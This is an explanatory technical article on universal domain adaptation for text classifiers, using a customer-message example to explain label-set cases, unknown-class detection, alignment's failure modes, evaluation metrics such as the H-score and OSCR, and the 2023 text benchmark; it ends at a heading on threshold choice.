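# Universal domain adaptation for text classifiers: transferring to shifted data while flagging unknown classes

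## What does universal domain adaptation ask of a text classifier?

Universal domain adaptation (UniDA) is the machine learning problem of adapting a classifier to a new setting without knowing which of its classes occur there. The classifier has learned its classes from labelled examples in one setting. In the new one, the inputs look different, some of the classes may no longer occur and new ones may have appeared. Only unlabelled examples are available from the new setting. The classifier should keep sorting inputs of the shared classes correctly and mark everything else "unknown". *Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem, and most methods for it still come from computer vision. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) found it barely explored for language and built a set of text tests for it in *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional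 Shifts in NLP*.

### From emails to chat

Suppose a company trains a program to sort customer messages, using formal emails that staff had labelled as billing, delivery or warranty. The company now moves the program to live chat, where customers write in fragments and slang. The chats include no warranty questions, because those go through a separate form, but they do include messages about a new loyalty scheme that no email mentioned. The company has thousands of chat messages on file, none of them labelled.

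The program is a text classifier: it takes a text and returns one class from a fixed list. Its first part is an encoder, a pretrained network such as BERT or RoBERTa that turns the text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A final layer turns the vector into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z into class probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

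If a chat message about loyalty points gets the scores 2, 1 and 0 for billing, delivery and warranty, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these", so the program files the message under billing.

The emails are the source domain and the chats are the target domain. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define a domain as a feature space and a probability distribution over it, but note that people who work with text use the word loosely for a difference of topic, style, genre or register. This loose usage causes trouble for UniDA because a change of topic can be a change of domain or a change of class. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, use the task to distinguish the two. They divide the features of a text into background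 features, which do not depend on the label, and semantic features, which do. When a sentiment classifier goes from film reviews to book reviews, "book" replaces "movie" but "beautifully" still marks praise, so the topic is background. In a classifier whose classes are topics, a similar change of vocabulary may well mean a new class.

The move to chat causes two kinds of error. The program may file "pkg STILL not here??" under billing because late deliveries were never described that way in the emails. The domain gap is the accuracy lost to such errors on shared classes. The program may also file "where did my points go" under billing because it has no better class, and errors like this make up the category gap. These definitions come from Kim and colleagues, who thought earlier usage was vague. *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses the same two terms for differences in the data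 itself. Measuring the gaps by lost performance seems better for a classifier, since a large change in wording needs no repair if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Label sets and the four cases

The label set of a domain is the set of classes that occur in it. Write S for the source label set and T for the target label set. In the example S = {billing, delivery, warranty} and T = {billing, delivery, loyalty}. Three groups of classes follow:

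- Shared classes occur in both domains: S ∩ T = {billing, delivery}.
- Source-private classes occur only in the source domain: S \ T = {warranty}.
- Target-private classes occur only in the target domain: T \ S = {loyalty}.

The correct output for a chat message is its shared class if it has one and "unknown" otherwise. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) treats all target-private classes as one class, which gives |S ∩ T| + 1 possible correct outputs, or three in the example. The classifier cannot be limited to those three because nothing in its training data shows that the warranty class is missing from the chat messages. It therefore keeps all its source classes and gains an "unknown" option, and any chat message it labels as warranty is misclassified.

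*Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four ways the two label sets can relate. The last column of the table gives what You and colleagues call commonness, the number of shared classes divided by the number of all classes, |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|.

| Case | Label sets | Classes in the chats | Commonness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | S = T | billing, delivery, warranty | 1 |
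| Partial | T ⊂ S | billing, delivery | 2/3 |
| Open | S ⊂ T | billing, delivery, warranty, loyalty | 3/4 |
| Open-partial | each has private classes | billing, delivery, loyalty | 1/2 |

Before 2019, researchers had built separate methods for each case, all designed to be used when the case was already known. The definition by You and colleagues instead gives the model no prior knowledge of the label sets. The model must classify a target input correctly if its label belongs to the common set and mark it "unknown" otherwise, and it must work stably over a wide range of commonness.

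The text tests that Kim and colleagues built cover a narrow range of commonness, from 0.27, where news headlines share 3 of 11 classes, to 0.44, where user requests share 8 of 18. Commonness counts classes and ignores how many texts each one has, so loyalty is one class in four even if it accounts for 40% of the chats. The running example's value of 1/2 could also come from an open case with three old classes and three new ones. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse* therefore describes a pair of domains by three proportions, which for the running example are 1/4 source-private, 1/2 shared and 1/4 target-private.

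The method is not told which case it faces because finding out would require labels. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, a paper on images, note that the difference between the label sets cannot be predicted while the target data are unlabelled. The company could read a hundred chats, and it would notice the loyalty scheme, which accounts for 40% of messages. But a class that makes up 1% of the chats has a 37% chance of being absent from a random hundred, and new classes can appear later.

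An adaptation method that does not suit the case can make a classifier worse, at least on images. Saito and colleagues compared five adaptation methods in all four cases with a source-only baseline, which is trained on source labels without adaptation. One of the five was the network that You and colleagues had proposed in 2019 for the universal task itself. In the partial case it scored 52.9%, 34.2% and 39.7% on three image benchmarks, while the baseline scored 75.9%, 57.0% and 49.9%. *GLC++* (2024), also on images, uses a failure of this kind to argue that a method designed for one case is of limited use in practice. Only Saito and colleagues' own method beat the baseline on every benchmark in every case, so robustness across cases is possible on images but hard to achieve.

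### What adaptation and detection each leave out

Two older research fields each cover half of the task. According to *TrustLoRA* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, work on generalisation under shift considers only accuracy and has no option to reject an input, while out-of-distribution detection rejects inputs from unknown classes but doesn't address misclassified inputs from known classes.

Closed-set adaptation, which assumes that both domains have the same classes, belongs to the first field. It trains the network to handle chat as it handles email, but the network still labels every chat message as billing, delivery or warranty. It therefore cannot flag the loyalty messages as unknown, however well it closes the domain gap.

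An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects those below a cut-off as "unknown". If we put one in front of the email classifier, it could reject chat messages because their wording is unfamiliar, even though only an unknown class should lead to rejection.

Experiments on text show that a detector can badly confuse shifted data with unknown classes. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen foreign text as more foreign than a randomly chosen familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on sentences from film reviews and scored new texts by how improbable they were under the model. This score separated Yelp reviews of businesses from the film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987. But a sentiment classifier trained on the same film reviews labelled 94.4% of the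 Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of film reviews. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded predictions as accurate as those on film reviews. Arora and colleagues suggest that when mostly the background has shifted, it may be better to work on adaptation than on detection.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, report a starker contrast. They used RoBERTa without further training and scored each text by the distance of its vector from the centres of the known classes. When the familiar and foreign texts were film reviews from two different collections, both sorted into positive and negative, the AUROC was 0.996. When the texts were news items from a single collection and the foreign ones belonged to new classes, it was 0.550. This is the opposite of what UniDA requires, because the detector flags known classes from a new source and misses new classes from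 the old source. Nearest-neighbour distance gave a smaller gap, with 0.967 on the reviews and 0.816 on the news. Ordinary fine-tuning on the source labels brought the scores based on class centres to 0.893 and 0.877. The fine-tuned detector therefore reacts about equally to a new source and to new classes, so its score still doesn't distinguish the two.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not remove the problem. A detector built on a classifier's vectors measures how far an input lies from the training inputs, and one built on class probabilities measures how unsure the classifier is about which old class to choose. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class. The researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance score separated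 the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. "My points haven't been credited to my account" could pose the same difficulty for the email classifier, because it reads much like a billing complaint and training on the emails did not require an encoder to separate the two. On text, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise found new classes much harder to detect when they shared the surface form of the old ones.

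A change in style can also hurt a detector that works well enough on new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set seven detectors to each reject three quarters of the images from new classes. At that setting, all seven rejected far more correctly classified images when the images were corrupted or in a new style.

UniDA is easily confused with two related tasks. In open-set recognition, a classifier must reject unseen classes at test time, but it doesn't move to a new domain or receive unlabelled texts from one. New-class discovery goes further than UniDA by sorting the unknown inputs into separate new classes, which Li et al. (2021) attempt for images in *Domain Consensus Clustering for Universal Domain Adaptation*.

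### What full alignment does to unknown messages

The standard tool of closed-set adaptation is alignment, which is training that makes source and target vectors hard to tell apart. A common form is the domain-adversarial network, in which a second classifier tries to predict from a vector whether the text was an email or a chat. Training adjusts the encoder so that the first classifier labels emails correctly while the second cannot tell emails from chats. If the second classifier does no better than chance, the chat vectors have the same distribution as the email vectors. Alignment can work very well in the closed case but does damage in the open-partial case, as some simple arithmetic shows.

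Suppose that 300 of 1,000 chats are about billing, 300 about delivery and 400 about the loyalty scheme, while the emails are 40% billing, 40% delivery and 20% warranty. If the classifier gets every email right and the match between email and chat vectors is exact, 400 chat vectors must lie in the billing region, 400 in the delivery region and 200 in the warranty region. At best, all 600 billing and delivery chats fall in the correct regions, and the 400 loyalty chats fill the remaining places, with 100 in billing, 100 in delivery and 200 in warranty. Shared-class accuracy is then 100%, but unknown-class accuracy is zero, so the H-score, the harmonic mean of the two, is also zero.

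A cut-off applied afterwards does not fix this, because once the distributions match, any rule based only on the vector rejects the same share of emails as of chats. To mark 400 of the 1,000 chats as unknown, it would also have to reject 40% of the emails, all of which belong to known classes.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result. Let a class make up a proportion ρ_S of the source data and ρ_T of the target data. If the source error is zero and the match is exact, the target error is at least |ρ_S − ρ_T|. In the paper's example, the source domain has equal numbers of cats and dogs and the target domain has 75% cats, so target accuracy is at most 75%. The argument uses only proportions and vectors, so it also applies to text. For "loyalty or not", the proportions are 0 and 0.4, so the error is at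 least 40%.

This is called negative transfer, where adaptation makes the classifier worse. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025), which also studies images, attributes it to aligning the domains without allowing for label sets that may differ. The damage can reach shared classes too. If half the emails had been about warranty, 30% about delivery and 20% about billing, the billing region would have room for only 200 chats. At least 100 of the 300 billing messages would end up elsewhere, so shared-class accuracy could not exceed 83%. Alignment can also cause harm when there are no new classes. If the chats were split evenly between billing and delivery and the emails kept their original mix, an exact match would push a fifth of the chats into warranty.

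Real training never reaches an exact match, so these figures describe a limit that a working system may be far from. In the image tests by Saito and colleagues, the domain-adversarial network did much worse than the baseline in the partial case, scoring 42.2% against 75.9% on one benchmark. But it beat the baseline in five of six comparisons in the open and open-partial cases. Those scores are averages that do not show separately how well the network handled unknown images, but they give reason not to assume that alignment always does worse than the baseline when the label sets differ.

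Wu and colleagues propose a weaker form of alignment than equal distributions. They require only that the target density not exceed the source density by more than a fixed factor anywhere in the vector space. In the cat and dog example, a factor of 1.5 allows a perfect classifier. The rule also works when a class disappears. If warranty falls from 20% of messages to none, the rest grows from 80% to 100%, and a factor of 1.25 is enough. But no finite factor covers a new class such as loyalty, which goes from nothing to 40%, and the rule still places every chat vector where some email vector already lies.

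A universal method therefore has to align the shared part of the chats and leave the rest out. Li, Pu and colleagues treat this as two problems, separating the unknown classes and aligning the common ones, and each is hard to solve before the other. If the company applies a cut-off first, the change in wording outweighs the other differences between messages. Kim and colleagues rejected that order for their text tests because it would classify all target inputs as unknown. If the company aligns first, it also aligns the loyalty messages, which should be left out. Wu and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee its accuracy on the target without assumptions about how the two domains are related, and in some cases the shared and unknown classes provably cannot be separated. Many methods try to solve both problems together by weighting each target input by how likely it is to belong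 to a shared class and updating the weights during training. Li, Pu and colleagues cite an observation from earlier work that shared and unknown inputs have similar weights at the start of training, so many unknown inputs are included in the alignment, and later training may not undo the effect.

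## How are success and difficulty measured?

A universal method can fail at classifying texts from shared classes or at flagging texts from unknown ones, so researchers score the two abilities separately. They hide the labels of labeled target texts during adaptation, then check the classifier's output against those labels.

### Two accuracies and the H-score

Shared-class accuracy is the share of shared-class target inputs that get their correct class. A billing chat marked "unknown" counts as an error here, just like one filed under delivery. Unknown-class accuracy is the share of target-private inputs that the classifier marks "unknown". The H-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

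H = 2 × a_shared × a_unknown / (a_shared + a_unknown)

Of the 1,000 chats in the earlier example, 600 are about billing or delivery and 400 are about the loyalty scheme. Program A never outputs "unknown" and files 540 of the 600 correctly. Its shared-class accuracy is 90% and its unknown-class accuracy is 0%, so its H-score is 0, although it handles 54% of all chats correctly. Program B files only 420 of the 600 correctly but marks 240 of the 400 loyalty chats "unknown". Its accuracies are 70% and 60%, which give an H-score of 64.6%. A program that marked every chat "unknown" would also score 0. Because the H-score is a harmonic mean, it can never exceed twice the smaller accuracy. Accuracies of 90% and 10% give an H-score of 18%, whereas their ordinary average is 50%.

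Image researchers first measured success as You and colleagues did, by treating all unknown classes as one class and averaging the accuracy over the classes. Program A would score 60% on this metric, with 90% on each of the two shared classes and 0% on the unknown class. With 150 shared classes instead of two, it would score 89.4%. Because this average can hide a failure to detect unknown classes, *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) proposed the H-score. On one image benchmark, You and colleagues' network scored 89.2% by the old metric but had an H-score of 63.5%. On text, Kim and colleagues found that the same network marked nothing "unknown" in any of their eight tests, so its H-score was always zero, even where it classified 73.6% of the shared-class headlines correctly.

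The H-score requires unknown inputs, and the closed and partial cases have none. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (Deng and Jia, 2023), a study on images, notes that the score then reduces to accuracy on the shared classes. Deng and Jia also argue that the ratio of known to unknown inputs biases the H-score. For a finished classifier this seems wrong, insofar as each accuracy is calculated within its own group. If loyalty fell from 40% of the chats to 10%, programs A and B would keep their H-scores, although A would overtake B on the share of all chats handled correctly. The ratio can still matter indirectly, because a method adapts to the mixture of target texts it receives.

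The average H-score over several training runs can differ from the H-score calculated from the average accuracies. Suppose a method's two accuracies are 90% and 10% in one run and 10% and 90% in the next. Each accuracy averages 50%, which would give an H-score of 50%, but the H-score is 18% in both runs. Kim and colleagues average both accuracies and the H-score over four runs, so readers cannot recompute the H-scores from the accuracies printed beside them.

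### Ranking and decision

Most methods reject inputs whose familiarity score falls below a threshold. A low H-score can therefore mean that familiarity scores don't separate shared classes from unknown ones well, or only that the threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC and the open-set classification rate (OSCR) remove this ambiguity by covering all thresholds.

Suppose three shared-class chats have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two loyalty chats have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a shared and a loyalty chat, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of shared inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it is also 5/6.

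AUROC ignores whether an accepted chat then gets the right class. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced OSCR on images to take this into account. For each threshold θ they compute two rates:

- CCR(θ), the correct classification rate: the share of shared-class inputs that score above θ and get their correct class.
- FPR(θ), the false positive rate: the share of unknown inputs that score above θ.

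The OSCR curve plots CCR against FPR. At the right-hand end, where the threshold is low enough to accept every input, CCR equals ordinary accuracy on the shared classes. Papers often report the area under the curve, which is the fraction of pairs of one shared-class input and one unknown-class input in which the shared-class input is classified correctly and scores higher. If the classifier misclassifies the chat with score 0.8, three of the six pairs qualify, so the area is 0.50.

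CCR(θ) is simply the shared-class accuracy at that threshold, and 1 − FPR(θ) is the unknown-class accuracy. Every point on the curve therefore has its own H-score. For the five chats:

| Threshold | Shared-class accuracy | Unknown-class accuracy | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0% | 0% |

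The AUROC of 0.83 and the OSCR area of 0.50 are the same for all five rows.

Deng and Jia found an extreme case of this on images. They adapted OSCR to universal adaptation by using the area under the curve when there are unknown inputs and plain accuracy when there are none. With uncalibrated scores, one of their methods, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, averaged 86.3% on this measure but had an average H-score of only 0.1%. Rescaling the scores raised these averages to 87.3% and 80.3%. The uncalibrated version scored zero even in tests without unknown images, so its fixed threshold must have been rejecting nearly everything, although its scores ranked the inputs well.

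A good ranking helps little, though, if nobody can find the right threshold. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*, Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) found that the H-score of some models was nearly zero at most thresholds and rose only in a narrow range. They tuned their methods on labelled target data from separate validation scenarios, which a company with only unlabelled chats doesn't have.

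The area can also hide poor performance at the thresholds that matter. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. At a threshold that let 10% of the foreign characters through, the network still classified 90% of the digits correctly. At a threshold that let 1% through, it classified 8% correctly. They therefore reported CCR at several fixed false positive rates. A related measure, FPR95, is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) reports it alongside AUROC, OSCR and plain accuracy. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) describes a further difficulty with very confident classifiers. If many scores equal 1 to any reasonable precision, no threshold can separate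 them, and the OSCR curve stops before it reaches low false positive rates.

For universal adaptation, the H-score at the method's own threshold seems a better main metric than the OSCR curve, because a classifier in use has to decide whether to flag each text as unknown. The OSCR curve is most useful when the H-score is poor, since it shows whether changing the threshold could improve the score.

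### The 2023 text benchmark

Kim and colleagues turned four existing text collections into eight pairs of source and target domains. All their main results on text are H-scores on these pairs.

| Collection | Classes | Difference between the domains | Shared / source-private / target-private classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines | news category | year: 2012 to each of 2013–2017 | 3 / 4 / 4 |
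| Amazon reviews | product category | sentiment of the review | 11 / 10 / 10 |
| MASSIVE | broad intent of a user request | narrower intents within each class | 8 / 5 / 5 |
| CLINC-150 | broad intent of a user request | narrower intents within each class | 4 / 3 / 3 |

HuffPost supplies five of the eight pairs, all with 2012 as the source. For Amazon, Kim and colleagues have the classifier predict a review's product category instead of the usual star rating. They use the stars to define the domains, with one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and exclude three-star reviews.

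MASSIVE and CLINC-150 contain requests sorted by intent, or what the user wants done. MASSIVE has 18 broad classes and 60 narrow ones, and CLINC-150 has 10 broad and 150 narrow. The benchmark uses the broad classes. For each shared class, it puts half of the narrow intents in the source domain and the other half in the target domain, as if the billing emails were all refund requests and the billing chats were all questions about invoices. CLINC-150 also has a class of out-of-domain requests, which accounts for 1,200 of its 23,700 texts according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CLINC150* (2020). The 4/3/3 split covers only the ten broad classes, so it excludes these requests.

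In the two intent collections built this way, the meaning of the requests changes between source and target but their style need not, unlike in a move from email to chat. A target request from a shared class expresses an intent that never appears in the source data. It counts as shared only because the benchmark uses the broad labels, and would be unknown under the narrow ones. Kim and colleagues state the underlying assumption that narrow intents in the same broad class have enough in common for a model to transfer between them.

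Kim and colleagues sorted the class names alphabetically, then made the first ones shared, the next ones source-private and the rest target-private. With a 2/1/1 split of billing, delivery, loyalty and warranty, this rule would make loyalty the class that disappears and warranty the new one, the reverse of what happened to the company. The rule comes from image benchmarks. For example, Fu and colleagues sorted 345 image classes and made the first 150 shared and the next 50 source-private.

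An alphabetical split is easy to reproduce and prevents researchers from choosing classes that suit their method, but it is unrelated to why classes appear or disappear. Although the HuffPost headlines come from different years, the "new" classes are new only because of their place in the alphabet. In practice, a new class may well be similar to an old one, as questions about loyalty points are to billing complaints, and an alphabetical split includes such cases only by chance.

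Kim and colleagues checked the effect of the rule with three random splits each of MASSIVE and CLINC-150, and concluded that the methods compare in the same way whatever the split. Their results support this only loosely, because the best method varied between splits and one method's H-score on MASSIVE ranged from 39.9% to 63.9%. A difference of a few points on a single alphabetical split is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

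All eight pairs are also open-partial, meaning that the source and target each have classes the other lacks. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a method stays reliable when no class has disappeared or no new one has appeared, which was part of the original requirement for a universal method.

### Performance Drop Rate and Distinction Difficulty Score

Kim and colleagues wanted pairs of varying difficulty, so they defined one measure for the domain gap and one for the category gap. Both start from the same BERT classifier, fine-tuned on the source labels without adaptation.

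The Performance Drop Rate (PDR) compares its accuracy on source test texts, acc_s, with its accuracy on target texts from the shared classes, acc_t:

PDR = 100 × (acc_s − acc_t) / acc_s

If the email program gets 90% of emails right and 72% of the billing and delivery chats, the PDR is 100 × (90 − 72)/90 = 20. The PDR measures the loss relative to the starting accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 48% also gives 20.

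The Distinction Difficulty Score (DDS) uses the vectors inside the model. Kim and colleagues fit a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the vectors of the source texts. For each target text they then compute the Mahalanobis distance from this distribution, which counts a deviation as larger when it lies in a direction in which the source vectors vary little:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

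Here x is the text's vector, μ the mean of the source vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. Finally they compute how well this distance separates the unknown target texts from the shared ones:

DDS = 100 × (1 − AUROC)

If a loyalty chat is farther from the emails than a billing or delivery chat in 80% of all such pairs, the AUROC is 0.80 and the DDS is 20. Random guessing gives a DDS of 50, so a DDS of 36 is much closer to chance than it looks on a scale that runs to 100.

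| Target domain | PDR | DDS |
|---|---|---|
| HuffPost 2013 | 7.87 | 19.67 |
| HuffPost 2014 | 20.69 | 27.79 |
| HuffPost 2015 | 20.47 | 25.71 |
| HuffPost 2016 | 25.00 | 31.19 |
| HuffPost 2017 | 33.62 | 31.74 |
| CLINC-150 | 11.59 | 13.45 |
| MASSIVE | 36.14 | 23.92 |
| Amazon | 15.45 | 36.04 |

MASSIVE has the largest domain gap. A classifier with 90% accuracy on its source texts would get about 57% on the shared classes of the target. But its DDS is only the sixth highest of the eight. Amazon shows the opposite pattern. A change of sentiment makes product categories only a little harder to recognize, but an unknown review lies farther from the source than a shared one in only 64% of pairs. The two gaps can thus vary separately, which is a good reason to measure both. On HuffPost they mostly grow together as the years pass, though 2015 is slightly easier than 2014 on both.

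Computing the PDR requires the correct class of every shared target text, and computing the DDS requires knowing which target texts belong to unknown classes, so nobody can compute either from unlabelled texts before deployment. The company could estimate both by labelling a sample of chats, but it would then learn much of what universal adaptation assumes the company doesn't know.

Both measures also depend on the encoder and how it is trained. In the news experiment by Uppaal and colleagues, fine-tuning alone would lower a difficulty calculated like the DDS from 45 to 12 for the same texts and classes. Kim and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance for the DDS, but in their main comparison of methods they thresholded the highest softmax probability because it had worked best. A pair with a high DDS may therefore be easier for a method that uses another score.

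The PDR may reflect differences in the classes tested as well as the domain gap. The source test set presumably contains source-private classes, while the target accuracy covers only shared ones. Suppose a fifth of the emails are about warranties, and the email program gets all of those right and 85% of the others. Its source accuracy is then 88%. If it also gets 85% of the billing and delivery chats right, its accuracy on the shared classes hasn't dropped, but the PDR is 3.4.

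A low DDS does not guarantee a good H-score either. The AUROC used in the DDS compares two groups of texts that both come from the target domain. If the change from email to chat moved every vector equally far from the emails, the distances could stay perfectly ordered and the DDS could be zero, but a threshold set on the emails would reject every chat.

### Text benchmarks since 2023

*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with new classes in text, with 960,438 texts in 12 languages. In each language, a classifier first learns four topics, and three test stages then add more until there are between 10 and 14. The benchmark covers far more languages than most work on unknown classes, and it tests how a system copes as classes accumulate.

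This benchmark does not test universal adaptation, because it has no source-private classes and no deliberate change of domain. All four original topics remain in every test set, and their test texts come from the same pool as the training texts. When a BERT classifier is frozen after training, its accuracy on the English topics it was trained on barely changes, from 99.8% at the first stage to 99.9% at the last. Systems must also sort unknown texts into new classes, rather than only mark them "unknown". The benchmark matches these classes to the true ones and reports accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall, whereas the 2023 benchmark reports the H-score.

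The frozen classifier also shows why a single overall accuracy is hard to interpret. Its accuracy on English falls from 57.0% at the first stage to 28.5% at the last, although the classifier has not changed and still recognises the old topics almost perfectly. The drop occurs because the old topics make up four of seven classes at the first stage and four of fourteen at the last. The H-score would be zero at every stage because the classifier never rejects anything.

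Work on unknown classes is still much rarer for text than for images, according to *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025). Time series now have two universal adaptation benchmarks, Mussard and colleagues' and the earlier *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025). For text, the 2023 benchmark still seems to be the only one that combines a changed domain with both new classes and classes that have disappeared.

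## Can a confidence score and a threshold make the split?

The simplest universal classifier combines a closed-set adaptation method with a detector and changes neither. Kim and colleagues included this recipe in their text tests, as a comparison for methods built for the universal task. For the running example it has three steps:

1. Adapt the email classifier to the chats with a closed-set method, as if every chat were about billing, delivery or warranty.
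2. Give each chat x a familiarity score s(x).
3. If s(x) is above a threshold w, output the class with the highest probability. Otherwise output "unknown".

The first step treats the loyalty chats like all the others, so the recipe can work only if they still score lower than most billing and delivery chats after adaptation.

### Adapting as if all classes were shared

The oldest closed-set method in these tests is the domain-adversarial network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Its encoder and its domain classifier, the part that tries to tell emails from chats, can learn in the same pass because of a gradient reversal layer between them. This layer passes each vector forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the training signal by a negative number. The same error therefore makes the domain classifier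 better and the encoder's vectors less useful to it. In effect the encoder minimises

L_class − λ L_domain

where L_class is the loss on the email labels, L_domain is the loss of the domain classifier and λ sets the weight of alignment.

The motivation is a bound on the target error from earlier theory. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + β

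An estimate of the distance is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier that separates the domains. If it misclassifies 10% of texts, the distance is 1.6, and if it can only guess, the distance is 0. Alignment reduces this term. But β is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains. Ganin and colleagues note that the target error can be low only when β is low. For a classifier without an "unknown" output, the loyalty chats alone make β at least 0.4.

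A second method adapts the encoder without forcing the two sets of vectors together. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, first continue BERT's original training on unlabelled target text. They select 15% of the word pieces, hide most of them and train BERT to predict the originals. From "pkg STILL not ____??" the encoder can learn how customers complain about late parcels in chat, with no label at all. The classifier then learns from the emails while the word prediction continues on the chats:

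L = λ L_class(emails) + (1 − λ) L_words(chats), with λ = n / (n + m)

Here n and m are the numbers of source and target texts in a batch. Karouzos and colleagues used 4 source and 32 target texts, so λ was 1/9 and word prediction got most of the weight. They also found that the minimum of this mixed loss, which can be computed without target labels, is a good point to stop training.

In the universal case, this method has an advantage over DANN in principle. Predicting words in loyalty chats teaches the encoder the vocabulary of the loyalty scheme, and the loss doesn't reward moving those chats into the billing region, though it doesn't prevent it either.

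The third method, AdSPT, returns to adversarial training but changes how the language model classifies. In *Adversarial Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (Wu and Shi, 2022), the model receives a review followed by a soft prompt, which is several learnable vectors, and a masked word. The soft prompt replaces a hand-written phrase such as "It was", and each domain has its own. The model labels the review by comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the masked position. A domain classifier predicts the review's domain from the vector at that position, and training adjusts the encoder and prompts to increase the classifier's error.

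Both teams tested their methods on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, transferring between four types of product. Karouzos and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 91.74%, against 89.93% for the source-only baseline and 90.78% when word prediction stopped before the classifier was trained. Their version of DANN reached only 87.68% even after tuning, which is below the source-only baseline. AdSPT averaged 93.14%. Most of its advantage came from the prompts, since soft prompts without adversarial training reached 92.45%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 88.25%. The two teams' averages are not directly comparable because they used different language models and amounts of unlabelled text. In both studies, adversarial alignment contributed little or lowered accuracy, even in the closed case it was designed for.

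Work on closed-set adaptation in 2026 still builds on the mixed loss of 2021. *MixedPEFT* (Rawhani, Karaboğa and colleagues, 2026) combines that loss with two kinds of small trainable add-on, adapters and low-rank matrices, and leaves BERT's own parameters frozen. Training updates 7.7 million parameters, about 7% of the model's total. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the domains are genres of text. The method averaged 76.39% macro-F1 (the mean of the classes' F1 scores) over 20 changes of genre, 1.26 points above DANN, whose scores the paper took from an earlier study. Training on labelled target text averages 79.02%, less than three points higher. Every genre has the same three labels, so this progress narrows the domain gap but does not address the category gap.

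### Scoring a message

The second step needs a score that is high for familiar texts. Kim and colleagues tried three such scores. Suppose the adapted classifier still gives "where did my points go" class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The first familiarity score is the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p(class k | x)

The confidence score for this message is 0.67. With three classes, a confidence score can never fall below 1/3. It depends only on the differences between the class scores, so −8, −9 and −10 would give the same 0.67 as 2, 1 and 0, even if the message fit all three classes poorly.

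The second score is the cosine similarity to the nearest training text:

s(x) = max_i (z · z_i) / (‖z‖ ‖z_i‖)

Here z is the vector of the chat and z_i is the vector of the i-th training email. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the chat has the vector (3, 4) and the nearest email, a complaint about a missing refund, has (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The highest possible value is 1, so the chat counts as very familiar based on a single email.

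The third score uses the Mahalanobis distance. The Distinction Difficulty Score measures this distance from one normal distribution fitted to all source texts, whereas the familiarity score uses one distribution per class and takes the nearest:

s(x) = −min_k √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

Here μ_k is the mean vector of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their class means. Because of the minus sign, higher scores indicate more familiar messages. Suppose the billing emails have mean (5, 2) and uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The message differs from the mean by 1 standard deviation in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Its distance is √(1 + 16) = 4.12, so its score is −4.12 if the other two classes are farther away. The refund email is 2.06 from the same mean.

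With these invented numbers, the message looks familiar by cosine similarity but unfamiliar by Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance therefore seems better here, but the second coordinate might just as well measure how informal a text is. The billing and delivery chats would then also lie four standard deviations out, and the score would reject them along with the loyalty messages.

### Choosing the threshold

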